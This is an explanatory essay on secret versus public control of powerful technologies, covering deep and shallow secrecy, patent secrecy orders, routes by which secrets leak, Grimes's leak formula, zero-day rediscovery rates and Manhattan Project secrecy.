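# Public versus secret control of powerful technologies, and whether secrecy can last

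## What does it mean for a technology to be secret, public or publicly controlled?

Governments and companies have kept some of the past century's most powerful technologies secret, including nuclear weapons, codebreaking methods, spy satellites and, in the 2020s, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People have argued for about as long over whether such secrecy can last and whether anyone has a right to it. The argument is hard to follow without definitions, because a technology can be secret in one respect and public in another.

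Before August 1945, for example, very few people had heard of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. On August 6 the United States destroyed Hiroshima, President Truman announced what the weapon was, and within days much of the world knew that atomic bombs existed and roughly what one could do to a city. But a small number of American officials and officers still controlled the bomb, deciding how many to build and when to use them, and the design stayed classified.

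### Knowledge, use and control

A technology is publicly known if outsiders know it exists and roughly what it can do. It is in public use if ordinary people and organisations can use it themselves. It is under public control if authority over it lies with institutions that answer to citizens, such as an elected legislature or a regulator, whether or not those institutions publish the details. After Hiroshima, the public knew about the atomic bomb but could not use it. How far the bomb was under public control is harder to say, because most of the officials involved, unlike the president, did not answer to voters.

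Each of these conditions can hold without the other two. North Korea's nuclear weapons are public knowledge because the government has tested them and parades its missiles, but ordinary North Koreans can't use them, and no institution accountable to North Koreans has authority over them.

A technology can be in public use with little public knowledge and no public control. Parents in nineteenth-century America bought Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup to quiet their babies. It contained morphine, but no federal law required the label to say so until 1906, and no public body decided whether the syrup was fit to sell. Use nearly always brings some knowledge, and buyers knew that the syrup worked, but they did not know what was in it or that it could kill.

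The early American spy satellites come close to being an example of public control without public knowledge. President Eisenhower, who was accountable to voters, approved the first programme, Corona, in 1958. The CIA and the Air Force ran it behind a cover story about scientific satellites, so voters did not know about the spy programme and could not hold him to account for it.

Corona fits the definitions of both public and secret control, so the two terms are not opposites. Control is secret when a group makes decisions about a technology while hiding its members, aims or capabilities from the people affected, and Corona was certainly controlled this way. Some people would deny that it was also under public control. Definitions can't settle whether it is right for a democracy to combine the two.

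### What a keeper can hide, and from whom

The most complete form of secrecy hides a technology's existence. A lesser secret is its feasibility, the fact that it works. Physicists in several countries understood by 1940 that an atomic bomb was conceivable, and after Hiroshima they knew that one worked. That knowledge is valuable to anyone deciding whether to spend a fortune trying to build one. A technology's capability can also be secret. A rival may know that a satellite passes overhead every day without knowing how small an object its camera can pick out. Design, the knowledge of how to build the technology, can stay secret long after its existence, feasibility and capability have become obvious.

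The last two items are easier to overlook because they are not technical. A government may admit that it owns eavesdropping equipment but keep its use secret by concealing whose calls it records. It may also conceal the rules about who can order the equipment switched on, on what grounds, and who can refuse. A citizen who wants to know whether officials are abusing a technology may care a good deal about its use and rules, and very little about how it works.

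Companies usually want to keep their secrets from competitors, and states from rival states. But legislators, outside scientists and ordinary citizens usually end up ignorant too, often as a side effect. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) pointed out that a state's own citizens, in whose name and with whose taxes it acts, generally have a stronger moral claim to the information than the foreigners it is planning something against.

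Pozen also warned against treating "the government" as a single actor. He imagined a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few people in the White House. If they told a handful of Justice Department lawyers, the public would know no more than before, but the plot might well not go ahead, because the lawyers' job is to enforce a law that forbids it. An account of who a secret is kept from therefore has to include people inside the government as well as outside it, since a rival's spies can know more about a programme than the legislators who fund it.

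### Deep and shallow secrets

A secret is shallow if outsiders know that somebody is withholding something from them, and deep if they do not suspect it. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties. In her kind of case, as Pozen retells it, a boss holds a closed meeting about an employee's performance. The secret is shallow if the employee knows about the meeting but not what her boss said there, and deep if she does not know that the meeting took place.

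The difference matters because a person who knows that a secret exists can ask about it, search for it, complain or bargain. The target of a deep secret can do none of this, however clever or vigilant she is. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010), written for people who request government records under freedom of information law, points out that it is difficult to request a record when you do not know that it exists.

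A secret's depth is separate from its importance and from how carefully people guard it. After August 1945, the design of the atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded information in the world, but it was a shallow secret, because everyone knew that the design existed and that they were not allowed to see it.

Scheppele treated deep and shallow as two separate boxes. Pozen argued that secrets of state lie on a scale between them, and he proposed measuring depth in four ways:

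- how many people know that there is a secret;
- what kinds of people know (ten officers from one agency count for less than ten people from agencies with different duties);
- how much they know, including whether they could work out where to look;
- when they know, and above all whether they find out while they can still affect the decision.

By his definition, a secret is deepest when "a small group of similarly situated officials" conceals a thing's existence from the public and other officials, so that nobody else can learn about it, check it or influence it. It is shallowest when ordinary citizens understand that officials are denying them information and can roughly guess what it is. A programme that the executive has disclosed to the legislature and the courts but not to the public falls in between.

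The fourth measure has awkward consequences. Pozen would still call the assassination plot a deep secret if the public learned of it a minute after the prime minister died, because it would be too late to object. By the same reasoning, the bomb was still a deep secret with respect to the decision to drop it, because Truman's announcement on August 6 came after that decision had been carried out.

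Published rules about secrecy make individual secrets shallower. Americans can read the general rules for classifying documents, which gives them some notice of what the government keeps secret. Few would be surprised to learn that the names of undercover agents are classified. But general notice doesn't prepare people for every secret. Pozen discussed the radiation experiments that the US government carried out on people during the Second World War. Everyone knew that the president was fighting a war and keeping some of his methods secret, but hardly anyone could have inferred the experiments from that.

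Whether a secret is deep or shallow depends on how it is described, which Pozen called the problem of specification. The wartime bomb programme was a shallow secret if the secret was that the United States was developing new weapons, since everyone expected that, but a very deep one if the secret was that it was developing a nuclear weapon. Pozen admitted he had no general answer. He suggested asking whether people had meaningful notice of the particular thing, which is sensible but leaves room for argument and gives any secret-keeper a reason to describe the secret as broadly as possible. A company with an unreleased AI model could truthfully claim that everyone assumes such models exist, even though what its own model can do might come as a complete surprise.

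### The main legal tools

Governments usually keep information secret through **classification**. In the United States, an authorized official who decides that disclosing information would damage national security classifies it as confidential, secret or top secret. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see it. Pozen cited official reports that executive agencies carried out 23.4 million classification activities in fiscal year 2008, a record at the time. Classification ordinarily covers information that the government produces or controls. Nuclear weapons are the major exception, because American law treats information about their design as "born secret", meaning secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it.

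**Trade secrets** are the equivalent for companies. The law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Courts can punish an employee who takes a secret formula, but not a competitor who works it out independently or by buying the product and taking it apart. The protection has no fixed end date, and the company does not have to convince an official that secrecy benefits anyone else.

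Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to publish the invention in return for a temporary monopoly. Mondaq's *With Patent Enforcement Persistently Uncertain, High-Tech Startups Should Rediscover Trade Secrets* advised young technology companies that this monopoly is no longer reliable enough to justify publishing, since American courts may refuse to enforce a patent that the Patent Office has granted. This is advice from the legal trade press and doesn't measure what companies do, but it shows how doubts about patents can lead inventors to choose secrecy.

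**Secrecy orders** let a government stop the publication of a patent. To get a US patent, an inventor must describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it, which is a problem if the invention is a weapon. Congress allowed the government to suppress such applications during both world wars, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended that power to peacetime. Lily Nestor, a law student, describes the process in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026). Patent Office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send any matches to the relevant government agency. If the agency finds that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the application is placed under a secrecy order. The inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention must keep it secret or face fines and prison, and the patent cannot be issued until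 the order ends.

In peacetime the government must renew each secrecy order every year. An inventor can petition against an order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but Nestor thought success unlikely because the inventor may never learn what the objection was. Inventors can also seek compensation, a right that a House committee in 1980 called "more illusory than real". But two inventors who sued the Air Force received $63,000 in a 2015 settlement, which is among the documents collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

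The list of sensitive subjects is itself classified, so outsiders can't see the rules for deciding what is kept secret. The most recent version they can properly read dates from 1971. It includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. Britain has a similar power under section 22 of the Patents Act 1977, and Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish* reported that its detailed screening criteria are also unpublished.

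At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 American secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office imposed 356 new ones that year, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40.

The 6,471 secrecy orders differ in what they restrict and whose inventions they cover. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, distinguishes orders that only control unlawful exports, orders that treat the application like any other classified material, and a general kind for other cases. Of the 356 new orders in 2024, 145 were of the export kind. Most orders fall on inventions that the government made or paid for. Orders on private inventors averaged about 15 a year over the five years to 2024, with none in 2024.

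Secrecy orders also show that a secret's depth depends on how broadly it is described. The system as a whole is about as shallow as state secrets get, because the statute is public and anyone can look up the annual totals. Many individual orders, though, are deep secrets to nearly everyone, since outsiders have no reason to suspect that the particular invention exists. An order can only hold back what is still secret. American patent law lets inventors disclose an invention and apply for the patent within a limited period afterwards, and Nestor argued that changes to those rules in 2013 made the orders less effective.

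### Three claims about secrecy

Opponents of secret technology tend to make three claims, often together. The first is that secrecy cannot last, because rivals will learn the secret or work it out for themselves. The second is that secret control is illegitimate in a democracy. The third is that control of a technology is more legitimate when ordinary people can use it. Legitimacy here means the right to hold and use power over others. It differs from acceptance, because people often put up with power that nobody has a right to.

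The claim that secrecy cannot last is factual, but it is too vague to test unless it specifies which secret is kept, from whom, and for how long. The atomic bomb's existence became public in a day, for example, but its design stayed secret for longer. The claims about legitimacy concern what is right. Evidence about matters such as what people learn from using a technology is relevant to them, but cannot establish them alone.

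Whether secrecy can last, whether secret control is legitimate, and whether the public should be able to use the technology are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. If every technical secret came out within ten years, somebody would still have held hidden power for those ten years, and whether they had any right to it would remain an open question. Lacking that right would not make the secret leak any faster. Even if secret control is always illegitimate, the remedy need not be to give everyone the technology, because oversight by a court or an elected committee with full access might be enough. And even if public use helps make control legitimate, something else might help as much, so some secret control could still be justified.

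## How do technical secrets get out, and how fast?

Whether secrecy can last depends partly on how secrets get out. An insider may disclose a secret, a spy may steal it, another group may make the same discovery, an outsider may work it out from visible traces, or the owner may reveal it by using the technology. The route affects who learns the secret and how much they learn. A spy can give a rival the complete design while the public learns nothing, whereas everyone can learn from a public demonstration that the technology works without learning how to build it.

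### Insider disclosure

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about PRISM and other programmes that collected people's internet communications. Readers learned that the programmes existed, whose data the agency was collecting and on what authority, but much less about the engineering. Insiders who go to the press are usually objecting to something their employer is doing, so they tend to disclose a technology's existence, use and rules more than its design.

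One insider talking is often not enough to expose a secret. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) listed warnings about NSA surveillance that came before Edward Snowden's leak. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the telephone company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. The press reported some of this and Congress got involved, but the surveillance did not become an acknowledged fact until Snowden produced documents.

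In the Tuskegee syphilis study, which began in 1932, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama, hid the diagnosis from them and left them essentially untreated. Its doctors published their results in medical journals throughout, so the study was secret from the patients but not from the medical profession. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Service, tried several times to expose the study before he succeeded in 1972. Another group of critics sent an editorial to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing came of it.

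Insiders also disclose secrets by accident. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that officials mistakenly declassified a 1956 report with detailed information on hydrogen bomb design. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found it in the public stacks of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs.

### Espionage

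Spies are usually sent to get a design, or at least enough of it to help their employer avoid expensive mistakes. A stolen design can remain secret from everyone else. After the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, the United States kept withholding the design from its own citizens and allies, although its main rival already had it.

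The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, thought this pattern was typical. It believed that a determined and unscrupulous adversary with enough time can usually get through an open society's secrecy, while secrecy works much better against "restrained friends" and incompetents, who are not a serious threat. The panel gave one example, the Soviet penetration of the wartime bomb project, and no count of failed espionage attempts.

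### Independent discovery

A group that never leaks can still lose its secret, because people elsewhere can have the same idea. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had apparently made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both invented the telephone in 1876. Such lists suggest that once the background knowledge exists, somebody, and possibly several people at once, will take the next step.

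Ogburn and Thomas took their cases from histories of science and marked some as doubtful. They also included discoveries made far apart in time, such as Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, published in 1865, and the similar results three botanists reached in 1900. A government would consider its secrecy very successful if it kept a weapon to itself for 35 years.

A list of discoveries that several people made independently shows that such coincidences happen but not how often, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy makes this point in *How common is independent discovery?*, which collects studies that tried to measure the rate. In one, a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Assuming the average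 project was half finished, Clancy put the risk at about 2.5% per project.

A study of protein structures found a similar figure, 2.9%. It is better evidence than the survey because researchers in that field deposit their results confidentially before publishing, so the records show when two teams had been working on the same protein. The figure for American patents was far lower, about 0.02%, even counting every formal dispute over who invented something first as a true case of simultaneous invention.

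If the chance that somebody else will publish an idea is 2–3% every year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. But people search harder for some ideas than for others. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggested that the annual rate for an important idea might be 10%, which would give it a 12% chance of remaining undiscovered for 20 years. He did not measure the 10%, but it is probably a better guide than 2–3% to weapons and codes, since many capable people are looking for those.

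Even good problems can go unsolved on one side of a border for a long time. American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation during the Cold War. When it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been stuck on for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on problems like it.

### Inference from visible traces

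Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a secret from information its owners have not hidden. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for the American magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion. He had worked out the arrangement without access to classified documents. The Department of Energy went to court to stop publication and eventually failed. Readers had no easy way of telling whether Morland was right until the lawsuit, which, as MacKenzie noted, drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of his guesses.

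Outsiders had been making such inferences since the start of the nuclear age. In 1946 a high school physics teacher reportedly calculated the size of an atomic bomb from the official history that the US government had published the year before. In the 1960s the government's Livermore laboratory secretly tested what outsiders could do, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes. The laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design a credible bomb using only unclassified information. They produced a design, though only on paper.

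Physical traces are harder to hide than written ones. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test, and President Truman announced the explosion before the Soviet government had said anything. The debris was evidence that a bomb had gone off, but it was of little help to anyone who wanted to build one.

### Using the technology

Most uses of a technology reveal that it works. The Defense Science Board claimed that nobody had ever kept the truly important discoveries secret, and gave as an example the fact that an atomic bomb can be made to work. The public learned this when the United States bombed Hiroshima, three weeks after the July 1945 test in New Mexico.

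Proof that something is feasible can change what other governments attempt. In the early postwar years, many people in France thought that only a superpower could build nuclear weapons. According to MacKenzie, the British test of October 1952 undermined that belief by showing that a country of about France's size could build them, and in 1954 the French government committed itself to a bomb.

Using a technology also increases the number of people who know its details. Once an army deploys a weapon, operators, mechanics and suppliers all need to understand parts of it. The Defense Science Board advised officials to reduce or cancel classification at that stage, except for information about a system's weaknesses. If a company sells a product that uses its technology, a competitor can buy the product and take it apart. Codebreaking and eavesdropping are easier to use secretly, because they work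 best when the target doesn't notice them.

### Why stolen documents are not enough

A rival with a complete set of documents may still be years from a working copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this is because much of what weapons designers know is tacit. Their definitions, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. People mostly acquire tacit knowledge by practice and by working next to someone who already has it.

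The physicists who started the American bomb project did not expect building the weapon to be hard. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its job would be too easy. Wigner thought it would be obvious how to put a bomb together once there was enough plutonium. The first plans for the laboratory provided for six theorists and twelve experimentalists, plus assistants. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

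Gaps in nuclear physics caused some of this growth, but practical problems caused much of it. The plutonium bomb worked by implosion, in which a shell of ordinary explosive squeezes a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The staff had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, how to make detonators fire almost simultaneously, and which crucibles could hold molten plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. The designers among them insisted that even the best computer models were approximations, and that learning to judge a design took years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing tests.

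The best evidence comes from countries that tried to copy a bomb. Soviet scientists had Fuchs's description of the American bomb, including a detailed diagram, and decided to reproduce it because that was safer than relying on their own design. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

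Britain had an even better start. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory. But none of them knew how to make the crucibles. They also never stopped the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with PVC tape. American officials said that China later gave Pakistan the design of a bomb it had already tested, and that Pakistani engineers still took several years to master implosion.

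MacKenzie gives approximate dates for the first five programmes to test a bomb:

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No evidence of it |

No later programme built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, but the dates don't show how much a lack of tacit knowledge slowed them. The Soviet Union had to build a whole industry to produce plutonium. Britain had less money, and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not regard their evidence as conclusive. They acknowledged, as a point against their argument, that the first tests in all these later programmes seem to have worked,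 although several of the teams had little or no contact with experienced designers. Teams can also gain relevant skills from work on civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons.

The argument from tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice, implies that secrecy can delay the spread of a technology but not prevent it permanently. Stolen documents let the Soviet Union pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had, but its engineers still had to learn the work by doing it. Tacit knowledge protects finished software less, because a stolen copy runs as well on the thief's computer as on the owner's, though the thief may still lack the skill to make the next version.

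### The Seitz task force's guess

At the end of 1969 the Defense Science Board set up a task force to advise the Pentagon on secrecy. One of the questions was how long classified information could be expected to stay unknown to potential enemies. The chairman was Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences. The other members were:

- Edward Teller, a principal designer of the hydrogen bomb;
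- the plasma physicist Marshall Rosenbluth;
- the chemist William McMillan;
- William McLean, who had led the development of the Sidewinder missile;
- Jack Ruina and Robert Sproull, both former heads of the Pentagon's advanced research agency;
- Gerald Tape, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission;
- Alexander Flax, who had recently run the National Reconnaissance Office, the spy satellite agency.

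Their report of July 1970 said "one may guess" that tightly controlled information will stay secret for perhaps five years on average, but that the Pentagon should not rely on secrecy for more than one year when the information is vital. Seitz was more pessimistic in his covering letter, writing that classified information was unlikely to remain secure for as long as five years and that it was more reasonable to assume that others would learn it in as little as one.

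The five-year and one-year figures conflict less than they seem to, because an average is a poor basis for planning. If secrets last five years on average and are equally likely to get out at any time, about 18% will be out within the first year. A general whose plans depend on one secret might reasonably find that too risky.

The Defense Science Board reported no dataset behind either number. The task force did not track a sample of secrets to see when each one reached a foreign government, and it said that limited time and staff had kept it from exploring the whole subject. Its members had an advantage over most people who write about secrecy because they had worked with secrets that had not come out. When Flax signed the report, the government did not admit that his former agency existed. But the members also disliked how much the Pentagon classified, and people who want less secrecy have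 a motive to believe that it doesn't work.

The estimates concern military technology and foreign adversaries, so they do not show how long a government can keep something from its own citizens. The task force also thought that detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques deserved protection much more than basic research, partly because a competent group can reproduce research findings once it decides to try. It noted that Britain and China had not taken long to develop hydrogen bombs despite elaborate American and Soviet efforts to protect theirs. Its main practical proposal, according to the official summary in *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, was to limit the classification of scientific and technical information to five years, with few exceptions.

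### A formula for leaks

David Robert Grimes, a physicist at Oxford, tried to replace this sort of judgement with a calculation. His target was conspiracy theories. In Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, he asked how long thousands of people could have hidden a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer. The same formula applies to any group with a secret:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

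- L is the probability that somebody in the group has exposed the secret by time t.
- t is the time in years.
- N is the number of people who could expose it, which stays constant.
- p is the probability that any one of them exposes it in a given year, by accident or on purpose.
- exp means the exponential function, e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets.

If each of N people independently has a chance p of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance that they all keep it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treated this last chance as the yearly rate of exposure and used the standard formula for events that occur at random at a constant rate. He assumed that a single leak is enough to expose the secret, and he left out spies, rivals and investigators.

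Grimes estimated p, the probability that any one insider reveals the secret in a given year, from three scandals that insiders had exposed. He assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each one came out, and worked backwards. For PRISM, he took the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 and six years of secrecy, which gives 4.09 in a million. For Tuskegee, he took 6,700 people and 25 years, which gives 4.20 in a million. For unsound forensic work at the FBI, exposed by the bureau's scientist Frederic Whitehurst, he took 500 people and six years, which gives 245 in a million. He used the lowest of the three to be generous to conspirators.

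Suppose a project has 125,000 people and lasts three years, about the scale of the wartime bomb project. If each person's yearly chance of leaking, p, is 4.09 in a million, the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year is about 0.40. Multiplying by three years gives 1.20, and the formula then puts the chance of exposure at 1 − exp(−1.20), or about 70%.

By contrast, a team of 50 people has a yearly exposure rate of about 0.0002, which gives a 0.2% chance that its secret gets out within ten years. At that rate, a small team could expect to keep its secret for longer than its members live.

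Three days after publication, a reader posted the comment *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) under the article. It pointed out that, for groups that shrink as their members die, Grimes had put a changing rate into a formula that is valid only for a constant one. In some of his graphs, the chance that the secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible because a secret can't become unexposed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) added up the risk year by year instead. The error did not affect the formula for groups of constant size, which both examples above use.

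The estimate of p is a bigger weakness than the error. Another reader objected that three cases cannot support a general value when one is more than fifty times as large as the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none, which is true, but they are still imprecise. Using the FBI figure raises the chance that the 50-person team is exposed within ten years from 0.2% to about 11%.

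The formula's result also depends on who counts as a member of the group. A reader's comment under *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*, a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a 1945 estimate from *Life* magazine that probably only a few dozen people had known the full meaning of the Manhattan Project, and perhaps a thousand others had known that it involved atoms. If N is 1,000 instead of 125,000, the chance of exposure in three years drops from 70% to about 1%. The comment is a weak source for the *Life* figures, but the arithmetic shows why organisations that want to keep a secret divide the work so that few people understand the whole.

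### How a team that never leaks can lose its secret

Grimes's formula covers only leaks by insiders, so it understates the small team's risk of losing its secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 10% chance that an outside group will independently discover what the 50 people are hiding. The chance that no outside group does so in ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance that no insider leaks is still 0.998. Multiplying the two gives about 0.35, so the team has about a 65% chance of losing its secret within the decade, almost entirely because of outside discovery.

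If the discovery rate is 3% a year, the figure is 26%. Neither rate is an estimate for any real technology. But even at the lower rate, outside discovery is more than a hundred times as great a danger to this team as a leak, so hiring fewer people or vetting them better would barely help.

A secret lost in this way may still be hidden from the public. If the rival group also keeps quiet, the first team loses its monopoly, perhaps without realising it.

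### The secrets that nobody can count

The philosopher David Coady objects to claims that secrets tend to come out. He argues that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still intact, however many there are, so nobody can work out what fraction of secrets come out. Hagen made the same objection to Grimes's estimate of how fast conspiracies collapse, which was based on three that had collapsed and none that had stayed secret.

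The size of this bias is unknown, but a hypothetical case shows how much it could matter. If, for every programme like PRISM that came out within six years, nine of the same size did not, the chance of exposure in that period would be 10% instead of the 50% that Grimes assumed. Then p would fall to about 0.6 in a million, and the chance of exposure for the 125,000-person project would fall from 70% to 19%. Nothing in Grimes's data rules out that many hidden programmes.

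Hagen's other criticisms would lower some of Grimes's estimates of p and raise others. Grimes dated the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when doctors had penicillin and withheld it, although the deception began in 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers that estimate from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million. The PRISM estimate counts all 30,000 NSA employees, though most presumably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 knew, p for those people would be a hundred times higher than Grimes calculated.

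Hagen also disputed the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret, and past cases support him. Klein, Drake and Binney all spoke out about surveillance before Snowden, and Whitehurst's complaints about the FBI laboratory took years to have any effect. Grimes therefore estimated how often an insider exposes a secret with enough evidence that people have to believe it, rather than how often insiders talk. His three cases can't show how that rate varies from one organisation to another.

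One secret can last for decades even if most secrets like it are exposed much sooner. Hagen therefore went too far in claiming that, because the Tuskegee study lasted 40 years with thousands of people in a position to expose it, no valid analysis could dismiss a theory about a conspiracy of that size and age.

Other things being equal, more people and more time mean more chances of exposure, as the model implies, and Hagen himself accepted that larger conspiracies are more exposed in this sense. But the model's numbers are unreliable, because the value of p could be several times too high or a hundred times too low. A figure like 70% should therefore not carry much weight in an argument about whether a real programme could have stayed hidden.

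Coady's second point, which matters more for technology, is that secrecy has not necessarily failed when a secret comes out, because many plans need it only for a while. A government that wants to surprise an enemy next spring may not care if historians learn everything in ten years.

### Software flaws as a test

Studying secret software flaws partly avoids the counting problem. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Intelligence agencies and criminals collect these flaws to break into other people's computers. Each one is useful only until somebody else finds it and the maker repairs it. If researchers can examine a whole stockpile, they can count the flaws that are still secret as well as those that have come out.

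For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits, programs that take advantage of undisclosed software flaws. They obtained the data from a private group that developed the exploits. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stockpile.

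The same year, *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, reached a much higher figure. It studied more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and the Android phone system, and estimated that 15–20% of them were discovered independently by at least two parties within a year.

RAND compared a private collection of flaws with those that became public, so it missed any flaw that a second group had found and also kept secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris used flaws that people had reported to the makers, many of whom pay rewards for reports. The rewards attract many searchers to the same popular programs, so these flaws are probably rediscovered more often than those that skilled attackers choose because they are obscure. The true rate of rediscovery for a government stockpile in those years may have been between the two studies' estimates.

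If these rates stayed constant, about 44% of the flaws would be lost in ten years at the RAND rate and 80–90% at the higher one. Both are far above the 0.2% that Grimes's formula gives for leaks from a 50-person team. When researchers can count the surviving secrets too, they find that many last for years and that outsiders are a serious threat even to a group that keeps quiet. This does not settle Coady's objection for weapons or surveillance programmes, which nobody can sample in the same way.

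Both sets of figures are out of date, because they come from a time when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person a lot of work. AI systems have since become good at finding such flaws. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, had found a flaw in the widely used database software SQLite that only attackers had known about. The discovery was only partly independent, because Google's security staff had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, which narrowed the search.

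Rediscovery should become more common as searching gets cheaper, because more people can examine the same code and similar AI models are likely to notice similar mistakes. One Google case is not enough to estimate the increase. For anyone deciding in late 2026 how long a flaw will stay secret, the 2017 percentages are therefore better treated as a minimum rate of rediscovery than as a forecast.

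## What did the atomic bomb project keep secret, and from whom?

The leaders of the American atomic bomb project kept it secret from Germany, Japan, the American public and almost all of Congress until August 1945, but the Soviet Union learned of it years before most American legislators did. Although nobody can count the secret weapons programmes that never came to light, this one left an unusually full record of what its leaders hid and who found out.

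### Physicists and their journals

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the energy might multiply until there was enough for a bomb. Nobody yet knew of an element that would behave this way, but Szilard told few people about the idea, and in 1936 he gave his patent application to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934 but did little with it, as the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

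In January 1939 physicists learned that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split uranium atoms, a process they called fission. Only two people had thought of the chain reaction in the previous six years, but now Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week. The risk of independent discovery can evidently rise suddenly when somebody publishes the missing piece.

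Szilard, by then in New York, tried to persuade physicists to stop publishing on fission. In March 1939 he and Edward Teller argued with Fermi, who wanted to publish but agreed to abide by the majority. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had made no such promise and published papers in *Nature* on March 18 and April 22. The second reported that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On April 29 a secret meeting on fission took place in Germany, and the war office started a secret project immediately afterwards. German scientists already knew about fission and might have started anyway, but the French measurements gave them a better reason to.

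A voluntary ban like Szilard's fails if one group refuses to join. Ord connected this with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each release something and disagree about whether that is wise, the group most in favour decides for everyone. A vote solves the problem only among the people who agree to be bound by it.

Szilard later had more success, persuading Fermi not to publish the finding that graphite was suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. In May 1940 he persuaded another physicist, Louis Turner, to hold back a paper on how to make plutonium and use it in a bomb. The month before, the National Research Council had set up a committee that got most American scientists to withhold papers on fission, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American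 history.

Withholding Fermi's paper on graphite may have hindered Germany, but it is hard to say how much, because rivals can overlook a published result if they do not know why it is important. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, rejected it and came to depend on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Yet Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. Similarly, an American team published its discovery of neptunium, the step before plutonium, that same year, but Soviet scientists picked it up only in 1943, after spies had told them that plutonium mattered.

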